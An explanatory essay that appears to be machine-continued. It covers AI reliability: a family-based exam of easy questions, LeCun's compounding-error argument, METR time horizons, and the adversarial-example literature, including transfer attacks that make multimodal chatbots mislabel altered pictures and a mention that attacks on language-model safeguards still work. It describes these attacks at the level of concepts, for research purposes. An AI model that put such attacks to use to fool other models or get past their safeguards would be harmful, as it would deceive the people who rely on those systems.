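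The final exam covers 20 of the skills with 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. According to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. At least three of four human raters had answered each original question correctly. The models answered every prompt six times and could not search the web or run code.

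A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for sixteen correct answers in total. This extends pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, from one prompt to a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. With 136 families, Astra's score has a sampling margin of error of about four and a half points either way, so small gaps between the leading models could be due to chance.

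The exam also has a lenient score, which Faisal describes as giving credit for solving a family at least once. The five best models all reach 100% on it. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap, and Astra's, at 7.6 points, is the smallest of any model. The lenient score barely distinguishes good models from bad ones, because the lowest lenient score in a group of twelve models that includes the weakest was 98.5%.

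### Scattered slips or repeated failures?

Very different patterns of error could produce a score of 92.4% on families. Suppose Astra's errors were random, with the same chance p of a right answer on every attempt. The chance of getting all 16 attempts in a family right would then be p^16 = 0.924, which makes p about 99.5%, so Astra would get only about one attempt in 200 wrong.

Alternatively, each failed family might contain one variant that Astra always gets wrong and three that it always gets right. In that case, 7.6% of families fail, a quarter of attempts in those families are wrong, and accuracy on single attempts is 100 − 7.6/4, or 98.1%.

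Faisal gives the actual single-attempt scores for Astra, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which show which pattern is closer. Kelly and colleagues report strict scores between 80.5% and 92.4% for the five best models, so the table gives ranges for Sol and Neon.

| Model | All 16 right | Accuracy implied by scattered errors | Accuracy implied by one variant always wrong | Actual accuracy |
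|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 80.5% to 92.4% | 98.7% to 99.5% | 95.1% to 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.5% to 92.4% | 98.7% to 99.5% | 95.1% to 98.1% | 96.8% |

All three models make far more errors than the first pattern allows. Astra makes about as many as the second pattern predicts, and the other two fall within that pattern's range. Astra's 97.8% accuracy on 3,264 attempts (544 prompts, six times each) means about 72 wrong answers. If these had been scattered at random, Astra would have passed only about 70% of the families and failed about 41. It actually failed the equivalent of about ten. That is roughly seven wrong answers per failed family, close to the six produced by one variant that fails on every attempt.

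The errors are therefore heavily concentrated in a few families of questions. The best models get most easy questions right essentially every time. For the rest, asking again is unlikely to help much.

But the totals don't show how the errors are divided within a family. Seven wrong answers out of 24 could come almost entirely from one variant, or the model could miss each of the four variants once or twice in six attempts. In the second case, the whole family would be hard for the model, and the differences between variants would not matter.

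The perfect lenient scores don't settle this either. If the lenient score requires only one right answer anywhere in a family, a model could score 100% while always failing three of the four variants. If it requires at least one right answer for each variant, the model doesn't fail any variant every time, and the errors must come from variants it fails often.

### Chance and wording

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. This variation is a separate weakness from sensitivity to wording, where the chance of a right answer depends on the question's phrasing. A user who rewords a question and gets a new answer can't tell which weakness caused the change, because repeating the old wording might also have produced a new answer.

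Two models could each answer 75% of attempts in a family correctly, one because it has a 75% chance of success on every variant, and the other because it always gets three variants right and the fourth wrong. Only the second is sensitive to the differences between variants, but both do badly on the strict score, because the first has about a 1% chance of sixteen right answers in a row and the second has none.

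The two weaknesses need different fixes. Asking the first model many times and taking the most common answer would nearly always give the right result. This would always fail for the second model on the fourth variant, though phrasing the question in several ways might work.

To tell the models apart, a researcher has to run each variant repeatedly, estimate its success rate, and compare the rates. Six attempts per prompt are enough to detect large differences but not small ones. A variant with a true success rate of 75% will be answered correctly on all six attempts about 18% of the time, and on three or fewer about 17% of the time, so two equally difficult variants can look quite different by chance. Six failures out of six are much more informative, since a variant with a 75% success rate would produce them on average only once in 4,096 sets of six attempts.

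Even a real difference between variants may not come from the wording. If one picture in a family shows the mugs in a neat row and another shows them partly hidden behind each other, a model may fail on the second because the mugs are harder to recognize. To isolate the effect of wording, a test would have to ask the same question in several ways while keeping the picture and everything else fixed. The strict family score combines run-to-run variation with sensitivity to wording, objects and layout, so a failed family doesn't by itself show that rephrasing the question misled the model.

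### Pictures cause most of the errors

The error analysis suggests that wording is the smaller part of the problem. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% from miscounting distinct objects.

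The exam also has more prompts with pictures than without, but the difference is too small to explain this. Rojas counts 316 prompts with pictures, in 79 families, and 228 with text only, in 57 families, so 58% of the prompts have pictures. Even if every non-visual error fell on a text-only prompt, prompts with pictures would average about twice as many errors as text-only prompts.

Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer before answering helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A plausible explanation is that a model can recheck an addition or reread an instruction, but if it misreads a picture at the start, further reasoning builds on the same mistake.

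The errors cluster in one kind of task, where extra reasoning does little. This supports the view that they are repeated failures rather than random slips, because random slips should appear across all kinds of question, and extra reasoning should catch them about equally well everywhere. The analysis by type of error still doesn't establish that exactly one variant in each failed family always goes wrong.

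It also limits what the exam can add to the debate over GSM-Symbolic. Only three of the 136 families, or twelve prompts, test basic arithmetic. Another thirteen families test whether a model follows negative or formatting instructions that conflict with the answer it would naturally give. These are closer to what Jia and Liang found, because the model has to avoid an obvious but wrong response. The exam provides good evidence that current models still fail on some easy tasks, but much weaker evidence about how they handle a reworded arithmetic problem.

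### Six months of progress

Google's announcement *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that frontier models made "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months, but gives no figure.

Models have very likely made some progress, but the way the questions were chosen exaggerates it. Kelly and colleagues filtered the original questions in May and June 2026 using five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5), so the exam began as a collection of those models' mistakes.

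A new model that is exactly as reliable as GPT-5.5 but makes its mistakes on different questions will score higher on the exam, because nobody searched for the questions it gets wrong. Even GPT-5.5 might do better on a second try, since some of its original errors were bad luck. The filter applied only to the original question in each family, so comparing old and new models on the other three variants would reduce this bias. Some bias would remain, because a model that failed the original question is more likely to fail a close variant.

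## Do small error rates still defeat long tasks?

GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right on Humanity's First Exam, which is accurate enough for many one-off questions. But an agent takes many steps, and later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If an agent had a 97.8% chance of getting each step right, it would finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about a third of the time.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, turned this arithmetic into a general case against language models.

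### The compounding argument

LeCun's target is the way language models write, which he describes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. An autoregressive model picks one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next token from the longer text. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. A seminar slide that PPC Land quotes in *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* gives the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct, "assuming independence of errors":

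P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The same formula applies to an agent whose steps each succeed with probability p = 1 − e. The longest task it can complete with success rate s is n = ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent with 99% accuracy per step will almost never finish a task of a thousand steps, as LeCun's argument implies. But the table also shows that going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, while adding less than one point to single-step accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

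LeCun instead thought a solution would require models that are not autoregressive. In posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can make e smaller but denied that it can eliminate the problem. The formula doesn't establish that training has this limit. For a task of any fixed length, a small enough e brings the probability of success as close to 1 as desired, and the formula sets no lower limit on e.

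### Can an agent repair its mistakes?

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that none can be undone. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. On Humanity's First Exam, for example, the best models' errors cluster in a few families of questions. An agent with clustered errors will fail some tasks nearly every time and complete other long tasks without trouble.

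A reader commenting on the post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects to the other assumption, that a model can't recover from a mistake. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and treats whether trained systems can correct their errors as an empirical question.

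Repair can change the result completely. Suppose an agent goes off track with probability 1% at each step, and once off track gets back on with probability 20% at each step. After many steps it is on track with probability

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%,

and this no longer depends on the length of the task. Without repair, the agent would have a 37% chance of still being on track after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000.

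An agent can fix a bug that a test reveals, but some mistakes, such as sending the wrong email, are permanent. If one mistake in ten is permanent, the compounding argument still applies, but with a tenth of the original error rate, so tasks can be about ten times longer with the same chance of success. How much LeCun's argument limits a real agent therefore depends on how often the agent makes mistakes that it never notices or that nobody can undo.

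Uncorrected mistakes can also lead to new ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the information they needed, leaving only simple steps such as looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. To test whether the growing length of the text was the only cause, they planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, and the models then made more mistakes on later ones. Larger models were also affected, but reasoning models largely avoided the problem.

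For an affected model, LeCun's formula overestimates the chance of a correct answer, because the error rate e rises as errors accumulate. But reasoning models also generate text one token at a time, and their improvement shows that generating text this way does not make the effect inevitable.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so researchers need another way to measure their length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research non-profit METR, uses the time a skilled person takes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts.

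Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically collected about four human attempts per task. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its 2026 suite and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR usually runs each agent six times on every task, and then fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

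Here P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and METR estimates α and β for each agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of t where the fitted curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A 50% horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are often several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are also self-contained and a program can score them, so the horizon doesn't imply that the agent can do half of everything an employee does in two hours. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work among them.

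The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older suite of 170 tasks, the longest METR had recorded. But its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

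P(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord suggests this pattern would arise if a task consisted of many subtasks, the agent had to succeed at all of them, and it rarely recovered from mistakes. LeCun's argument has the same form but measures length in tokens rather than minutes.

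The model also fixes the ratio between horizons. It puts the 80% horizon at ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon at about 0.0145 times. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came reasonably close. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured value was 15. For Opus 4.5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27.

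In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for agents clustered around 0.6, and all were significantly below 1. An agent that had worked through the first hour of a task without failing therefore seemed less likely to fail in the next.

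The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal further away. These are the values for Opus 4.5 if each curve has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | about 44 minutes | about 15 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve | 27 minutes | about 7 seconds |

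The falling failure rate explains part of the gap but still predicts 44 minutes instead of 27. Ord was puzzled too, because the estimated k for Opus 4.5 was similar to that of other agents. He concluded that horizons at a 99% success rate, which he thinks much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

### Why the measured gap may mislead

Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is the point where a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths crosses 80%, not a success rate observed on 27-minute tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that once METR has chosen a logistic curve, its slope alone determines the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. A few unexpected failures on short tasks, or unexpected successes on long ones, flatten the curve. This can move the 80% point a long way, even if the agent's results on half-hour tasks stay the same.

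METR's fit also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption on the newer suite and found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. In that range, a small change in an agent's overall ability can shift its horizon considerably. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 is near the top of the range, but it comes from the older suite.

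Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can also widen the gap. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but its half-life is ten hours on half of the tasks and thirty minutes on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, not the 31 minutes implied by Ord's ratio. The overall failure rate seems to fall with time only because attempts that have lasted longer are more likely to be on the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

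In METR's results, GPT-5's success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, six runs of a task would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. Its 50% horizon therefore reflects average success across tasks rather than an even chance on each one.

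Zhao proves that a horizon curve can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Constant, falling or rising failure rates can all produce the same logistic curve, given the right mix of easy and hard tasks. If the curve is steep enough, however, only a rising rate fits.

Repeated runs can show whether the failure rate changes during a task. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the failure rate is constant (k = 1), two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than the two-hour run does, the failure rate must rise during the task.

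Applying this to METR's data, Zhao found no model with a clearly falling rate, judging by the 95% intervals. For the five strongest models on the older suite, every comparison between separately launched batches of runs indicated a rising rate. On the newer suite, the result depended on the source of the human times. On tasks that METR had timed directly, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

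Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics, though Zhao checked the proofs. A rising rate could come from compounding errors, or from tasks getting harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. Researchers would have to run agents on several lengths of the same task to separate these explanations. For now, the gap between 93 and 27 minutes shows that Ord's simple model fails for Opus 4.5's fitted curve, but not where in a task the agent goes wrong.

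### An average hides unpredictable failures

An agent that always solves the same third of two-hour tasks would be dependable for those tasks if users could tell in advance which ones it would solve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this predictability as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the instructions or environment, and safety, which concerns how much harm a failure does.

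They tested agents built on models from several companies, using τ-bench and GAIA, a set of general research questions. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only modestly more reliable. Readers later found a mistake in how an early version of the paper calculated consistency, so figures from that version need checking against the current one. The distinction between accuracy and reliability doesn't depend on that calculation. An agent can raise its average by solving new tasks while remaining just as erratic on others, and its users may be no better at guessing when to check its work.

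### Longer horizons on benchmarks

By May 2026, METR's suite was too easy to measure the best models properly. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives this model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, apparently rounded from METR's chart.

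| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

In the thirteen months after METR published its result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, both horizons grew more than tenfold, although the change of task suite makes the exact factors uncertain. The 80% horizon barely moved with Opus 4.5 and then rose sharply, so judging by that model alone would have understated the progress in reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that later models had become better at adapting to their mistakes. Ord gives the paper's estimates of the doubling time as 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213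 days for the 80% horizon, so the two grew at nearly the same rate over this longer period.

METR added longer tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that models still fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

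### Shorter horizons at work

Agents get much less far on their own when working on research tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. The figure covers only successes, so it does not show how many tasks failed.

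A November update reported how often agents succeeded without intervention. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Success also varied by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write software for running finished models.

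These figures put OpenAI's unassisted 50% horizon at around two or three hours, compared with the working week that Faisal reports for METR's tasks. The difference is greater for the 80% horizon, which Naam estimates at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools.

Part of the difference comes from how each organisation measures task length. METR times people who are new to a project, while an employee who knows the code may finish the same job several times faster. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed, since a researcher may step in to save time or change the goal. But some of the gap is real, because METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

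Agents came to complete much longer tasks despite LeCun's formula. On METR's benchmark, the length of task they could complete with 80% reliability rose from a quarter of an hour to several hours in little more than a year. But Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI and Google are still at a quarter of an hour or less. Nobody has a trustworthy measurement at 99% reliability. METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. If Mythos Preview had a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes. If its failures followed either of the other two curves fitted to Opus 4.5, it would be under a minute.

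## Can small, deliberate changes to an input still fool a model?

Neural networks can do far worse when someone is deliberately trying to make them fail. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to attack, includes one ordinary classifier for comparison. It labels 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but none when an attacker can shift every colour value by up to 3% of its range, even though the altered pictures look much the same to a person.

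### What counts as an adversarial example

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual definition. A picture is a list of numbers x, one for each colour value, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If its correct class is c, the attacker looks for a list of changes δ such that

argmax p(c′ | x + δ) ≠ c  and  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first condition means that the network no longer gives c the highest probability. The second means that no value changes by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a test of tiny pictures in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", researchers usually set ε to 8/255. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight.

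A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and for which no such δ exists. Nobody can try every possible δ, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the pictures that the network still labels correctly under all of them. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect by testing an assumption that most people took for granted, that a tiny change to a picture won't change its label. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

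minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

Szegedy and colleagues could only approximate the smallest change that would make a model mislabel a picture, but they found a barely visible one for every picture they tried. They altered a set of randomly chosen pictures, and the 2012 classifier that started the deep learning boom labelled all of them "ostrich".

Small, deliberate changes to an input fool a network far more effectively than random noise does. In one experiment, a network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one small network also fooled another of a different size 20% of the time, while larger random noise never did.

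### Many tiny changes, or patterns people can't see?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, moves the score by

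ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and each value shifts by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score moves by about 5.9. In a simple two-class model, that can take the probability of a class from 5% to 95%. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had size 0.01, they would typically move the score by about 0.015.

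Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. In support, they attacked a network as if it were linear, with a single calculation per picture, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. It found that a picture and its altered version fall in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above explains why linear models are easy to fool, but it describes a deep network only loosely.

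In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that networks give weight to details people can't see because those details are informative. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, and some of those patterns are too faint for people to notice and easy for an attacker to reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features.

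In one experiment, researchers altered CIFAR-10 pictures slightly so that an ordinary network saw the wrong class, then relabelled each picture with that class. To a person, every label in the new training set would look wrong. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. It scored 63.3% when the wrong classes had been chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

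In a second version, every picture of a given class had the same wrong label. All the dogs, for example, were labeled "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would call a normal dog a cat and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something useful from the invisible changes. This would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained separately on similar pictures are likely to learn the same faint patterns.

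The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs" because they exploit blind spots in one network rather than informative patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from truly useful patterns.

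Salvatore and colleagues offer a newer, geometric account. They estimated the number of dimensions occupied by all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real pictures of the class. A region with that many dimensions passes close to almost any picture, so a small change is enough to move the picture into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust. This is a correlation, though, and even the most robust networks had classes with far more dimensions than real pictures occupy.

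### Training on attacked pictures

The main defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attack has just altered. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of the worst error an attacker can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here L is the network's error on the altered picture, and y is the correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a standard procedure:

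1. Take a batch of training pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Compute, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and move it 2/255 in that direction. Undo any part of the change that exceeds 8/255.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run ten times.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on the altered pictures, with their original labels.
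5. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated network afresh.

Each round of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, which used a one-step attack, cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's confidence in its remaining errors was still high, averaging 81.4%.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some loss is to be expected, because the training stops the network from using patterns that help it classify those pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers with undefended ones of the same architecture or, for about half of them, a related one. The defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes,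 and 8.5 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. With exact architecture matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points.

These averages include many older models. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench gets 93.68% of unattacked pictures right, only 1.1 points below the undefended classifier on the same list. But the robust classifier is a much larger network and learned from 300 million extra synthetic pictures. The best undefended classifier in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5%.

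### How robust are the best classifiers?

The CIFAR figures below come from April 2026 copies of RobustBench's rankings. The ImageNet figures are Bunzel's averages for 30 defended models, so the best of those models do better.

| Test | Largest change allowed | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
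| CIFAR-100, best | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, average | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy on the list rose from 44% in 2018 to 60% in 2019, 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still first in April 2026. That could mean progress has stopped, or just that researchers have moved on to other problems.

Some defences were less robust than they first appeared. MeanSparse had a robust accuracy of 75.28% on RobustBench's standard set of attacks, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four published defences near the bottom of the list have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

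Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much more computing power would help. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it. Accuracy on attacked pictures rises slowly along the curve and levels off near 90%, partly because some of those pictures no longer match their labels even to people. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best model took more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of up to a billion. It also covers only one family of networks and one small data set. The estimate is weak evidence about where the limit lies, but good evidence that simply scaling up this method is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures instead.

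### Models that read pictures and text

Current chatbots also accept pictures. Outsiders can't compute an attack on GPT-5.5 directly because OpenAI keeps the weights private, but they can alter a picture to fool a model with public weights and hope it fools GPT-5.5 too. This still works on some of the best-known chatbots. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

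In other experiments, success varied greatly between models. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) found that altered pictures transferred well to OpenAI's models but had limited success on Claude models. The paper suggests that OpenAI's models process images much like CLIP, a public network that matches pictures with text. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attacks aiming for a particular wrong answer succeeded around 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision, both small open models.

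Newer models show signs of improvement. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered pictures and their captions, then asked models whether the two matched. One attack succeeded about 69% of the time on the two smallest GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% and 47% on their GPT-5 counterparts. The paper's own attack was more effective, so these lower rates don't show how well the newer models would resist the strongest attack. Rates from different papers also aren't comparable with each other or with RobustBench, because the tasks, permitted changes and definitions of success differ.

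Deliberate attacks also work outside image recognition. People have devised ways to beat very strong Go programs (see the next section), and *PHANTOM* (2026) found that attacks on the safeguards of current language models are still possible.

### Was there still no robust solution?

Marcus wrote in 2018 that researchers had found no robust solution, and that is still true. The best defended classifier gets about 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right, while undefended classifiers can get 99.5% of the normal pictures right. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that networks were still "nowhere near as robust as human vision". But the rise from 44% to 74% is substantial, and Marcus did not predict that a solution would never come.

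RobustBench's main ranking also covers only part of what worried him. One of his examples was a lightly defaced stop sign that a network mistook for a speed limit sign. The standard test makes very small changes across the whole picture, so a classifier with a perfect score could still misread a sign on which paint or a sticker has greatly changed one small area.

The evidence supports Marcus's description of this weakness better than his explanation of it. He saw it as an extension of networks' failure to generalise beyond their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues partly agree, describing networks that work on natural inputs and fail on improbable ones. But Ilyas and colleagues found in an experiment that the patterns an attacker exploits also help a network label new, ordinary pictures correctly. Simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too, so the weakness is not unique to deep learning.

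## Does an exploitable weakness limit how capable a system can become?

The best Go programs are far stronger than any human player, but one of them lost almost every game to an attacker that beginners can beat. Go is a useful check because image classifiers are not much better than people at recognising objects, so their weakness to attack might reflect limited skill.

A skeptic could take this as evidence that there is a level of ability deep learning can never reach. Whether it is depends on what kind of mistake the program makes and how hard the mistake is to correct.

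### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. KataGo was the strongest publicly available program when the attacks began. Its neural network, trained by self-play (games against itself), suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

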